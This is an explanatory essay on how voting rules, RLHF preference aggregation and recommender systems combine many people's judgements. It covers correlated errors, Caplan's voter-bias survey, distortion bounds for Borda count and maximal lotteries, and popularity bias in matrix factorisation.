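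A success rate of 75 percent is better than the roughly 60 percent that individual voters managed, but far below what Condorcet's formula would give for groups of this size. Miller's simulations also start from what people said they wanted. He acknowledged that some of them would have wanted something else with better information, which these surveys couldn't show. The simulations therefore measure only the errors people make in turning their preferences into votes. Any mismatch between those preferences and people's interests, which Althaus and others have tried to estimate, is an additional source of error.

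### Votes that share a cause

Condorcet's independence assumption can fail even when voters never meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* gives the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on CCTV. Even if each juror studies the footage alone and votes in secret, almost all of them will make the same mistake. Adding jurors adds interpretations of the footage but no new evidence.

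Suppose the evidence available to voters is sound on nine questions out of ten and misleading on the tenth. Each voter has a 60 percent chance of being right when the evidence is sound and a 40 percent chance when it is misleading, which averages to 58 percent. If voters' errors were independent, a majority of 1,001 would almost never be wrong. Because they share the same evidence, the majority is almost always right on the nine questions and almost always wrong on the tenth, so its accuracy can't exceed 90 percent however many people vote. About 60 independent voters, each right 58 percent of the time, would do as well as ten million voters who share this evidence. The correlation between any two voters is only about 0.015, so it would be very hard to notice by comparing a few people's records.

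Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that Condorcet's two main assumptions are rarely plausible together. If we consider only cases with the same evidence, jurors' remaining errors may be independent, but when that evidence is misleading, jurors will do worse than a coin flip. If we consider all cases at once, it's plausible that jurors are usually right, but their errors are no longer independent.

Their alternative theorem rests on a weaker assumption. Voters may be incompetent on some questions, as long as a competence of 0.6 is at least as common as one of 0.4, and likewise for every other pair of levels equally far above and below one half. Adding voters then never makes the majority less reliable, but its reliability levels off at the chance that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the chance that they favour neither side.

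Another common cause is an opinion leader. Philip Boland and colleagues studied a model in which each voter copies the leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. A very large group remains almost certain to be right only if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that a voter judging alone is right. This limit is one in six when p is 0.6 and about one in fifty when p is 0.51. Above the limit, the majority of a very large group is wrong whenever the leader is, so the group is no more reliable than the leader. Following a real expert could still be an improvement. Miller similarly argues that deliberation can make each voter more competent while reducing the number of effectively separate judgements.

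### Whether the public's errors cancel

*Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, by Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1988), makes the best-known case that individual errors mostly cancel. Page and Shapiro collected American polls from 1935 to the late 1980s and found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58 percent of them, collective opinion never changed by as much as six points. Of the 556 significant changes they found, 44 percent were smaller than ten points. Only 31 of the 173 questions asked often enough to detect back-and-forth swings in opinion showed any.

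Stable totals are weak evidence of real opinions on their own, since a public that mostly answered at random would also produce them. Page and Shapiro replied that random answers would split evenly, whereas real results are often lopsided and consistent across related questions. This shows that some people have real opinions, but a minority with firm opinions could produce a lopsided total even if everyone else was guessing.

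Page and Shapiro's stronger argument is that public opinion changes for good reasons. Fewer Americans want to spend money on the space program during a recession, for instance, and support for a military response tends to rise after reports of an attack on American forces. Page and Shapiro admitted that such patterns are difficult to count, and judging after the event whether a change was sensible leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

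Even if public opinion responds sensibly to events, its level may still be wrong, because it can follow every real change while a constant systematic error remains. Page and Shapiro recognised this danger and warned that officials and news organisations sometimes mislead the whole public at once, citing the deceptions over the Tonkin Gulf and the Vietnam War. They also found that experts and commentators in the media could be associated with very large changes in opinion.

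The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the public makes systematic errors even when its information is balanced. His paper *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure* (2002) uses a 1996 survey in which 1,510 randomly selected Americans and 250 economists with doctorates answered the same 37 questions about the economy. Most answers were on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Question | Public's average | Economists' average |
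|---|---|---|
| Is high foreign aid spending holding back the economy? (0 = no, 2 = major reason) | 1.53 | 0.14 |
| Are companies that send jobs overseas holding it back? (0 = no, 2 = major reason) | 1.59 | 0.48 |
| Is inadequate education and job training holding it back? (0 = no, 2 = major reason) | 1.56 | 1.61 |
| Have trade agreements cost or created American jobs? (0 = cost, 2 = created) | 0.64 | 1.46 |

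Random answers could explain part of a gap between the public and economists by pulling the public's average toward 1, the middle of the scale, but they can't push it past 1. On 12 of the 18 questions about what was holding back the economy, the public's average was above 1 and the economists' was below it. Agreement bias may explain part of this, since agreeing meant calling something a problem on every question. It can't easily explain the trade question, which offered answers in both directions.

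Caplan also adjusted for income, job security, education, party, ideology and other traits. Economists and the public still differed by a statistically significant amount on 31 of the 37 questions. He concluded that people underestimate the benefits of dealing with foreigners, blame business greed for price rises that come from supply and demand, and are too pessimistic about economic progress. In *Majorities Against Utility*, Caplan (2008) wrote that voters' errors "compound rather than cancel".

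A shared lean doesn't always change a decision. In Caplan's example, voters who are slightly too hawkish will still choose peace if peace is clearly the better option. But if they must decide how much to spend on defence, even a slight lean will move the result. A shared lean also shifts any average or median. Francis Galton found that the median guess of an ox's slaughtered weight at a 1906 cattle fair was within 0.8 percent of the truth. The guesses were about as likely to be too high as too low. If a shared lean had raised every guess by a tenth, the median would have been about a tenth too high.

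### Economists as the benchmark

In *Reply to My Critics* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan observed that none of his three critics had claimed that voters' errors harmlessly cancel out. Much of the dispute has instead been about whether economists' opinions can show that the public is wrong.

Economists might favour markets because they are well paid and have secure jobs. *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (Caplan, 2002) tested this and rejected self-serving bias as the sole explanation. But statistical adjustments can't remove the effects of economists' shared training. People who learned from similar textbooks are no more independent than jurors who watched the same footage, so the 250 economists surveyed provide much less than 250 separate pieces of evidence. The survey can't show whether the textbooks are right, which would make the shared training expertise, or wrong, which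 would make it a common source of error.

In Cato Unbound's *Truth Isn't Self-Evident; Mistake Isn't Deliberate* (2006), Jeffrey Friedman argued that economists' current agreement with Caplan may be temporary, because their consensus has changed before. From a free-market perspective, he wrote, economics was a "disaster area" from the 1930s through the 1970s. Caplan conceded that economists aren't infallible, and claimed only that their views tend to be more sensible than the public's at the time. He thought this was probably true even during the New Deal, when many economists supported policies that economists now reject.

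Friedman and Bennett later argued that a doctorate makes someone an expert on the economics literature, not on the economy. They thought Caplan should have shown by argument that the public was wrong. In *Reply to My Critics*, Caplan (2008) responded that his book did repeat the classic arguments, and asked what could count as evidence of public error if massive disagreement with experts did not.

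Disagreement with experts is some evidence of error, but the strength of that evidence depends on the question. Foreign aid was such a small part of the American budget that it could hardly have hurt the economy much, and anyone can check the figures. Whether corporate downsizing helps the economy in the long run is much harder to check, so the claim that the public is wrong about it depends more on trusting economists.

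Other critics questioned the size of the gap. Kiewiet and Mattozzi defended the American public's record on free trade, and Caplan replied that they relied too heavily on a single survey question. Donald Wittman doubted that economists and the public were very far apart. Caplan answered that they differed much more than the public's far left and far right did. The Richmond Fed also calls the difference substantial, citing a later comparison by the economists Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales.

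Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) quotes a different objection from the philosopher David Estlund, that political questions are moral as well as empirical and that knowing what is best doesn't entitle anyone to rule. Even if economists are right that trade makes a country richer, that doesn't settle how to weigh cheaper goods for many against lost jobs for a few. A factory worker may be wrong about what trade does to national employment but right that it threatens the factory. Caplan found that income had almost no effect on people's economic beliefs, so most people were probably not just defending their own finances. His survey can therefore identify beliefs that are probably false, but it can't show how often acting on them would harm the people who hold them.

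The best remedy depends on why people share these errors. Caplan attributes them to *rational irrationality*, in which people indulge appealing beliefs when being wrong does them little harm, as in an election that one vote won't decide. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?* suggests the term "correlated errors" if the main cause is ignorance of economics. Better information should reduce errors caused by ignorance, but it would do much less for people who prefer not to hear it.

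## How counting rules treat majorities and strength of feeling

Even when people know their own interests and answer sincerely, the result can fail them, because most ballots record which options they prefer but not how strongly. In the earlier example of 100 people, the sixty who slightly preferred A outvoted the forty who cared much more about B. The ballots would have looked the same if the sixty had cared more than the forty.

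### What a ranking leaves out

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an even simpler case. Half of the voters prefer a to b and half prefer b to a, so the rankings give no reason to choose one over the other. Suppose the rule picks a. The voters who prefer a may be almost indifferent, with a utility of about ½ for both options, while the others have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a. Average utility is then about ¼ for a and ¾ for b. Picking b would be no safer, because the same ballots could come from voters with the opposite intensities.

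The term *distortion* comes from Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*. They were writing about software agents, which, unlike people, usually have an exact utility for every option but still have to vote with a ranking. For a voting rule f,

distortion(f) = the largest possible value of (average utility of the best option) / (average utility of the option f picks)

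In the example of 100 people, the ratio is 0.66 / 0.40, or 1.65. Distortion is the largest such ratio that any set of utilities could produce, so it doesn't measure how well a rule usually performs.

Early studies made each person's utilities add up to 1, so that nobody could gain influence by using bigger numbers. This assumes that people's utilities can be compared, a question on which Arrow and Harsanyi disagreed. It also makes it easy to derive the maximum distortion of *plurality*, which elects the option with the most first choices. With m options, the winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, and each of them must give it a utility of at least 1/m. Its average utility is then at least 1/m², and no option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most m², or 100 with ten options. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule that names a single winner from rankings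 can improve on the order of m².

Under these assumptions, Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, puts no limit on how many times more the best option could be worth to voters than the winner. Suppose a third of voters rank four options x, y, w, z; a third rank them w, y, z, x; and a third rank them z, y, x, w. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, y wins with an average of 2 points, against 1⅓ for each of the others. If voters care only about their first choice, y is worth nothing to any of them, because nobody ranked it first.

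These results favour plurality, which few theorists like. Anshelevich and colleagues also describe a more favourable model, in which people dislike an option in proportion to its distance from them, as on a left-right scale. Under the best rule, voters' total dislike of the winner is then at most three times their total dislike of the best option. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, object that this model rules out ordinary tastes. If Ann likes both jazz and opera, and Bob likes jazz, the model implies that Bob likes opera too.

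### Borda count and maximal lotteries

An option's Borda score is the number of options ranked below it, added up across all ballots. In the earlier example of seven voters, x scored 8 because four ballots ranked it above y and four ranked it above z. Option y won with 9 because three ballots ranked it above x and six ranked it above z.

Most of these voters prefer x to y, but nobody ranks y last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing y as rewarding broad acceptability over deep support. This protects people from options they can't stand, but critics complain that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

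A *maximal lottery* gives each option a probability of winning. Suppose 40 percent of voters rank the options a, b, c from best to worst; 35 percent rank them b, c, a; and 25 percent rank them c, a, b. Calculating the probabilities takes three steps.

1. Find the margin for each pair, which is the share of voters who prefer one option minus the share who prefer the other. Here a beats b by 30 points, b beats c by 50, and c beats a by 20, so every option loses to another.
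2. Compare a lottery with any rival option by averaging the margins over the lottery's possible winners.
3. Choose the lottery that no rival beats on average.

The lottery here picks a with probability 50 percent, b with 20 percent and c with 30 percent. Against a rival that always picks a, it loses 6 points on average from drawing b (0.2 × 30) and gains 6 from drawing c (0.3 × 20), so it breaks even. It also breaks even against b and c. Borda count would pick b, the option with the smallest chance in the lottery, because of its large win over c.

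If one option beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it, so it would pick x in the seven-voter example. With only two options, both rules are majority votes. Choosing a winner at random would be strange in a mayoral election, but it suits a chatbot, which can answer the same question in different ways.

### One score for many people's choices

Developers often train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a computer fits a score to each response, and further training makes high-scoring responses more common. The fitting usually relies on a model named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in which the probability that a person chooses x over y is

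P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here u(x) and u(y) are the utilities of the two options, e is about 2.718, and β is the sharpness of choice. When β is 0, people pick either option with equal probability. The higher β is, the more reliably they pick the one they prefer.

The formula describes someone with a single set of utilities, but developers fit it to comparisons from many people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores then rank the options exactly as Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because otherwise a higher or lower score would fit better. If people compare all pairs equally often, an option with a higher score has more predicted wins, since it has a better chance against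 any given opponent, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by wins. Ernst Zermelo had published the key equation in a 1929 paper on tournaments.

In the seven-voter example, x beats y 57 percent of the time, but the fitted scores predict that y beats x 55 percent of the time because y has more wins overall. Training can then widen y's predicted lead. In the standard formula, a response's new frequency is proportional to its old frequency times e^(strength × score). If a chatbot gave x and y equally often before, training at a strength of 10 would make it choose y over x about 88 percent of the time.

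Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. This saves most users a little time but deprives the others of information they need to pay for college.

A single model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks options by average utility if people's differences from the average follow the same pattern for every option. That condition fails here because users disagree far more about grant information than about ordinary advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, however many there are.

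Researchers tested the effect of pooling preferences on data from Anthropic, in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two responses and others the more harmless. They then tested scoring models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer for 3.7 percent of the prompts, one trained only on the helpfulness data for 52.4 percent, and one trained on both for 25.1 percent. Another method estimated a range of scores for each response and marked down responses whose range included low scores. In one version, marking these responses down cut the rate at which the model preferred harmful answers from 32.1 to 13.4 percent, without making it worse at judging helpfulness. The method could also mark down information about Pell Grants, on which users also disagree.

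Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer x to y. Somebody then adds a paraphrase of y that everyone finds slightly worse than y. Option x now has 120 points, y has 140 and the paraphrase has 40, so y wins although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Language models can produce many such paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to crowded groups of responses, but its result depends on how similarity between responses is measured.

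Many developers also replace divided judgements with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks each option by how many others it beats in one-on-one majority votes. A win by 51 to 49 then counts as much as a win by 99 to 1.

Public leaderboards raise the same problem. Chatbot Arena, as Gölz and colleagues described it in 2025, asked users to choose between answers from two anonymous models and ranked the models with a single Bradley-Terry fit. A model that is slightly better at most people's everyday questions could outrank one that is far better at a minority's harder tasks. The ranking can also depend on which models users compare, and Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often.

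### How imprecise choices carry strength of feeling

Random errors in people's choices can partly restore the information about strength of feeling that rankings leave out. Suppose the 100 people choose between A and B according to the Bradley-Terry formula. For the sixty, the options differ in value by only 0.1, so they often pick the one they value less. The forty make that mistake less often because their difference is 0.8.

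| Sharpness β | The sixty choose A | The forty choose B | A's share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 69% | 44% |
| 5 | 62% | 98% | 38% |
| 10 | 73% | over 99% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99% | 53% |
| No errors | 100% | 100% | 60% |

At a sharpness (β) of 5, A wins only about 38 percent of the comparisons, so B, the better option on average, will win in a large enough sample. A wins once β is above about 16. If people thought harder and chose more precisely, each answer would become more accurate, but the collective result could get worse.

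Gölz and colleagues trace the idea to Caragiannis and Procaccia, who considered what happens when each person votes for an option with a probability equal to its utility for them. Each option's expected number of votes then equals its total utility. If we rescale the sixty's utilities to add up to 1, they become about 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. The expected vote is then about 37 for A and 63 for B.

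This works only if people make more mistakes when they care less. Many mistakes have other causes, such as ignorance and confusing questions. If the forty didn't know which option was better for them and guessed, while the sixty voted without error, A would win by about 80 to 20.

### How large the losses can be

Even when errors depend on strength of feeling, they don't reveal it fully. Gölz and colleagues proved this for a population in which everyone has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses with the same sharpness, β. Suppose β is 5, and 1 percent of people have a utility of 1 for option a and 0 for every other option. The other 99 percent have a utility of 0 for a and about 0.004 for each of the other options. The minority almost always chooses a, the majority very slightly favours the alternatives, and a wins exactly half of its comparisons.

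All the other comparisons are ties too. If each person supplies only one comparison, the data are coin flips, and no rule can identify option a. But a's average utility is 0.01, which is 2.53 times that of each alternative (about 0.004). With many options, a random choice will almost always miss option a.

The cause is the curve in the Bradley-Terry formula. For a tiny difference in utility, the probability of choosing the better option rises above one half by 1.25 per unit of utility. The largest possible difference, a full unit, raises it by only 0.49, because a probability can't exceed 1. Weak preferences therefore count about 2.53 times as much, per unit, as the strongest ones. The general formula for this minimum loss, which the table calls D, is

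D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| Method | Worst-case distortion found in 2025 | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, with one comparison per person and many options | at least D | at least 2.53 |
| Maximal lotteries | D | 2.53 |
| Borda count | at most D², and at least about β when β is large | at most 6.42 |
| RLHF that must stay close to the original chatbot | can grow exponentially with β | depends on the case |

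Maximal lotteries are therefore the best possible rule by this measure. Their counterpart in chatbot training, *Nash learning from human feedback*, keeps the same guarantee when the chatbot must stay close to its original behaviour.

In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) later proved a distortion limit of 2D for both Borda count and the Copeland rule, which is about 5.07 at a sharpness (β) of 5. For Borda count, this is lower than the 2025 limit when β is above about 3.8. Plurality did much worse because similar options can split its votes. With 100 options, its distortion at the same sharpness can be almost 50. Plurality's advantage over Borda count in the older theory thus depended on the assumption that people rank options without error.

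RLHF's much larger losses arise when most comparisons involve responses that the chatbot can hardly ever give. For example, suppose the sharpness is 5 and 97 percent of people have utilities of 0.2 for response a, 0 for b and 1 for c, while the other 3 percent have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for the rest. Then b beats c 3.6 percent of the time and a beats c only 3.2 percent, so b gets a higher score than a if nearly all comparisons involve c. A chatbot that rarely gave c and must stay close to its original behaviour will then move toward b, whose average utility is 0.03, instead of a, whose average is 0.19. This error favours a 3 percent minority, so pooled comparisons don't always amplify majorities.

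Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. When the compared responses come from the chatbot's original output, a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores has distortion of order β, the best possible up to a constant factor. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by choosing what people compare, without changing the counting rule.

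Measured losses can be much smaller than the limits. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then checked the results against held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the group that lost most had an average distortion of 1.28. This is a mild test because the choice of coffee doesn't affect anyone's prospects.

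### Asking people how much they care

The most direct remedy is *range voting*, in which people score every option and the highest total wins. In the example of 100 people, B beats A by 66 to 40 if everyone scores sincerely. But the sixty can win by scoring A at 1 and B at 0, which gives A 64 points and B 36. If the forty exaggerate too, the totals are 60 and 40, the same as in a majority vote.

*Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) presents a randomized voting rule that uses only rankings and gives nobody a reason to lie. With m options, it guarantees a fraction of the best possible total utility on the order of m^(−3/4). For 16 options that is one eighth, before a constant factor, so ensuring honesty can mean losing much of the achievable utility.

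Rankings also encourage strategic voting. In the seven-voter example, if two of x's four supporters falsely put y last, y falls from 9 Borda points to 7 and x wins with 8. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every non-random rule with at least three possible winners sometimes rewards lying, unless one person decides everything. People who supply comparisons for chatbot training have the same incentive to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a training method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that largely removes this incentive by using a median of fitted models. A median doesn't move when someone exaggerates, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel.

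Some developers instead train a neural network to find a rule that discourages lying. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that such a rule can appear safe in training only because the search for lies that benefit the liar was too weak.

*Quadratic voting* discourages exaggeration. Each person gets a budget of credits to spend across many decisions, and casting v votes on one decision costs v² credits. The first vote costs one credit, the second adds three and the third adds five, so people stop buying votes when they would rather save the credits for other decisions. If they all think a vote has the same chance of being decisive, they buy votes in proportion to what they have at stake. Each of the forty might buy eight votes for 64 credits, and each of the sixty might buy one vote for one credit, so B would win by 320 to 60.

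The method fails if there is only one decision and unspent credits are worthless, because everyone then spends all their credits and the majority wins. It also rewards people who create fake accounts. One account with 64 credits can buy eight votes, but the same credits spread over 64 accounts can buy 64. Given how easily bots flooded the British vaping consultation, organisers would need to check identities carefully. If people paid with money instead of equal credits, the result would also reflect their wealth.

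Developers can learn more about strength of feeling without asking about it directly. Halpern and colleagues point out that response times give some information about it. They also report that two comparisons from each person can, under certain conditions, reveal which types of people make up a population. One answer can then help explain the other, which is impossible when every comparison comes from a different person.

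### Sharing decisions and protecting the worst-off

Proportional rules give each group a share of the decisions. If the sixty and the forty disagree about ten similar projects, majority votes let the sixty choose all ten, while a proportional rule lets them choose six and the forty choose four. If every project has the same utilities as the example, average utility rises from 0.40 to about 0.50, compared with 0.66 if B were chosen every time. Because shares depend only on group size, a group that hardly cares gets as much as an equally large group that cares a great deal.

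These rules also give voters a reason to free-ride. A voter who leaves a popular project off their ballot, expecting it to win anyway, may get more influence over the other projects.

A single decision can't be divided among voters, but a lottery can give each of them a chance of getting their way. *Random dictator* picks one voter at random and adopts that person's favourite option, so nobody gains by lying. Alipour and Goyal showed that it can do very badly when there are many options. For example, 100 people might each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.9 to everybody. Random dictator will pick one of the favourites, which gives an average utility of 0.01.

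Other rules maximise the utility of the worst-off group. In the example, they choose B, which leaves nobody below 0.5. MaxMin-RLHF is a version for chatbots. These rules ignore how many people gain or lose. If one option gives 99 people a utility of 0.9 and one person 0.2, and another gives everyone 0.25, they choose the second, which is far worse for 99 people.

Worst-off rules also need more information than developers usually collect. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, developers can't tell a population of indifferent people from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. In both cases, each option wins half the time. Asking people directly how badly off they would be gives everyone a reason to exaggerate.

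Chatbots can sometimes give different groups different answers, which isn't possible for a shared decision such as what a city builds on its riverfront. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that keeps distortion within the best possible limit for the members of every named group, even when groups overlap. Methods that protect only the worst-off group don't guarantee this for every other group. In the coffee test, the highest distortion for any group fell from 1.28 to 1.08 on average. But the system has to know who belongs to which group, and Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised answers may narrow what people see and reinforce their existing views.

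### The case for majority rule

All these remedies give up part of the advantages of simple majority rule. Under majority rule with two options, nobody can gain by voting insincerely, and nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

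Ignoring strength of feeling can also be an advantage. People may feel strongly out of fanaticism or malice, or weakly because they have long expected little, like the deprived forty who rated B at only 0.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues show how pooled comparisons can neglect a minority, but also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

With sincere and accurate votes, majority rule picks the option that is worse on average only when the minority has more at stake in total than the majority. In a 60-40 split, the minority must have more than 1.5 times as much at stake per person, and the forty in the example had eight times as much. In an 80-20 split, the minority must have more than four times as much. If four in five of the chatbot's users came from high-income families, telling everyone about Pell Grants would be better on average only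 if each low-income student gained more than four times as much from reading about them as each of the others lost. That seems likely when the grant decides whether the student can afford college.

If strength of feeling is unrelated to which side people are on, the larger side will usually have more at stake in total, so majority rule will usually pick the better option. People who lose one vote may also win the next. Majority rule is hardest to defend when the same people lose repeatedly on the issues that matter most to them.

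## Filling in missing preferences from other people's answers

Counting rules need each person's ranking, score or comparison of the options. On a large platform, most of these don't exist because nobody has time to watch every film or vote on thousands of proposals. Recommenders and consultation platforms therefore use *preference inference*, predicting how people would answer questions they weren't asked. The predictions come from other people's answers, so the size of a group can affect the result before anyone counts the votes.

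### Mostly empty tables

*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation on the future of Europe with 54,421 participants and 4,366 proposals. If every participant had voted on every proposal, there would have been about 238 million votes. Participants cast 892,273, or about 16 each, which is less than 0.4 percent of that total.

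Blanks are hard to interpret because a user may have rejected a film or never heard of it. Many recommenders record only views or likes and treat a blank as a weak sign of no interest, which counts against items few people have come across.

### How matrix factorisation fills the gaps

*Matrix factorisation*, a common way of making guesses like those in the Netflix example, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's number in the same position and adds up the results. If a user's numbers are 2 and 1 and a film's are 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted rating is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5. A computer adjusts all the numbers until the predictions fit the known ratings as closely as possible, then uses them to predict the missing ratings. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for, though one of them might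 separate comedies from thrillers.

Each position in the lists adds one pattern of taste to the predictions. Developers limit the number of patterns, partly to save memory and partly because a model with too many would fit the noise in the known ratings and predict the missing ones badly.

This limit can make the model miss a minority's preferences entirely. Suppose 80 users like the same 8 items, and 20 other users like 4 different items. The table holds 640 likes from the first group and 80 from the second, and the model treats every blank as a 0. If the model can use only one pattern, it can't represent both groups accurately.

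| What the single pattern describes | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| The tastes of the 80 users | 80 |
| The overall popularity of each item | 192 |
| The tastes of the 20 users | 640 |

The first option fits best, capturing 640 of the 720 recorded likes (89 percent), but it predicts none of the items the other 20 users like. Their predicted scores are all 0, so a system that breaks ties by popularity will show them items they don't like. Adding a second pattern would reproduce the whole table.

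The model keeps the tastes of whichever group supplied more data, even if that group has fewer people. If the 20 users had each liked 40 items, they would have supplied 800 likes, and the single pattern would have described them instead of the other 80 users.

### What users can change together

In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) proved a general version of this result for two groups with no tastes in common. In their model, a system keeps only patterns whose strength, called a singular value, exceeds some limit. When everyone in a group likes the same items, this strength is the square root of the group's total number of likes, so about 25.3 for the 80 users and 8.9 for the 20. If the limit is above the minority's strongest pattern and below the majority's weakest one, everyone in the majority gets their favourite item, and everyone in the minority gets a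 popular item that is worth nothing to them.

Some TikTok users have noticed that the platform rarely promotes books by marginalised authors, and have organised to engage with those books. Fedorova and colleagues worked out conditions under which such a campaign is sure to help. Suppose 80 users form eight groups of ten, each with its own popular favourite, and four other users like only one niche item. Each popular pattern has a strength of about 3.2 and the niche pattern has a strength of 2, so a system that drops patterns weaker than 2.5 drops the niche item. One person from each of the eight groups then rates the niche item 0.9, just below the 1 they give their favourite. The weakest of the nine patterns now has a strength of about 2.8, so the system keeps them all. The four users get the niche item, and everyone else still gets their own favourite.

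The helpers must not rate the niche item above 1, or the system would start recommending it to them. They also need rough estimates of the system's limit and of other people's tastes, though the method still works if these are slightly off. The guarantee applies to niche items whose fans like nothing else, and a weaker version covers groups whose tastes overlap.

Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads, in which a language model picked two books out of four for each reader. Without a campaign, at least one of the model's picks was right for 98.8 percent of readers. But when the alternatives came from popular authors, it recommended the books of ten niche authors to their own readers only 7 to 58 percent of the time. After the simulated campaign, that rate rose to at least 90 percent for every niche author, and overall accuracy hardly changed.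 The test conditions favored the campaign, because 80 percent of the readers of popular books took part and each niche author had only 10 to 26 readers in the test.

In a small survey accompanying this work, 32 of 100 users said they had acted to influence what other people see. Their false ratings make their own preference records less accurate but improve what others get. Fake accounts could use the same method to promote items that nobody likes, a case that Fedorova and colleagues leave for later research.

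### Popularity bias in recommenders

Real recommenders use many patterns, but they also serve many groups. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, found that the strongest pattern in the predicted scores closely matched the items' popularity. The similarity was above 0.98 (1 is a perfect match) in nearly every combination of model and dataset they tried. When they allowed fewer patterns on data from the film site MovieLens, popular films took a larger share of the recommendations. Training has a similar effect, because the model learns the strongest pattern first and may stop before it fully learns the weaker ones.

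Filling in missing preferences can strongly favour items that are already popular. On Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular 20 percent of items accounted for 86.3 percent of users' activity but more than 99.7 percent of the places in recommendation lists produced by matrix factorisation. The top 0.6 percent of items filled over 63 percent of the places. Lin and colleagues reduced this bias and improved the recommendations by penalising the strongest pattern during training.

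Some of this concentration would occur even if every prediction were as good as the data allowed. Suppose 60 percent of users would enjoy film A, the other 40 percent would enjoy film B, and the data don't distinguish the two groups. Showing everyone film A pleases 60 percent of them. Showing A to a random 60 percent of users and B to the rest pleases only 52 percent. The most accurate system would therefore recommend A to everyone, although only 60 percent of them would enjoy it.

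In *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, Kowald (2025) examined which users were served worse. He divided the users of three sites into equal groups by how much they liked popular items, and compared the recommendations each group got from matrix factorisation. The last two columns of the table give the *popularity lift*, or how much more popular the recommended items were, on average, than the items in the group's own history.

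| Site and rating scale | Average error, niche group | Average error, mainstream group | Popularity lift, niche group | Popularity lift, mainstream group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (1–5) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 57% | 22% |
| MyAnimeList (1–10) | 1.01 | 0.95 | 87% | 13% |
| Last.fm (1–1,000) | 42.5 | 41.1 | 10% | 33% |

Users with niche tastes got the least accurate predictions on all three sites, but the gaps are small (a twentieth of a star on MovieLens). The lift figures for films and anime look more serious, partly because the same increase is a larger percentage of a lower starting point. On the music site Last.fm, the lift was greater for mainstream users, which Kowald attributes to repeat listening that the measure doesn't count.

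A newer type of recommender gave the opposite result. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Amazon Music, tested a model that predicts the next item from the sequence of items in a user's history. On three of four datasets, including two from MovieLens, it recommended items that were slightly less popular than those in users' histories. On average, about 45 percent of the items in a user's history were less popular than the median recommendation, compared with 50 percent for a perfect match. On the fourth dataset, the match was already good. Remedies that pushed everyone toward obscure items mostly made the match worse.

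The two studies used different algorithms and different measures. A few very popular items can raise the average popularity that Kowald used, but they hardly affect a comparison of ranks. Researchers also use "popularity bias" to mean three things: how popular the recommended items are, how few items fill the recommendation slots, and how far the recommendations depart from each user's own history. A system can stay close to each user's history while concentrating attention on very few items. So popularity bias isn't an inevitable result of prediction, and a platform has to measure it for its own model and users.

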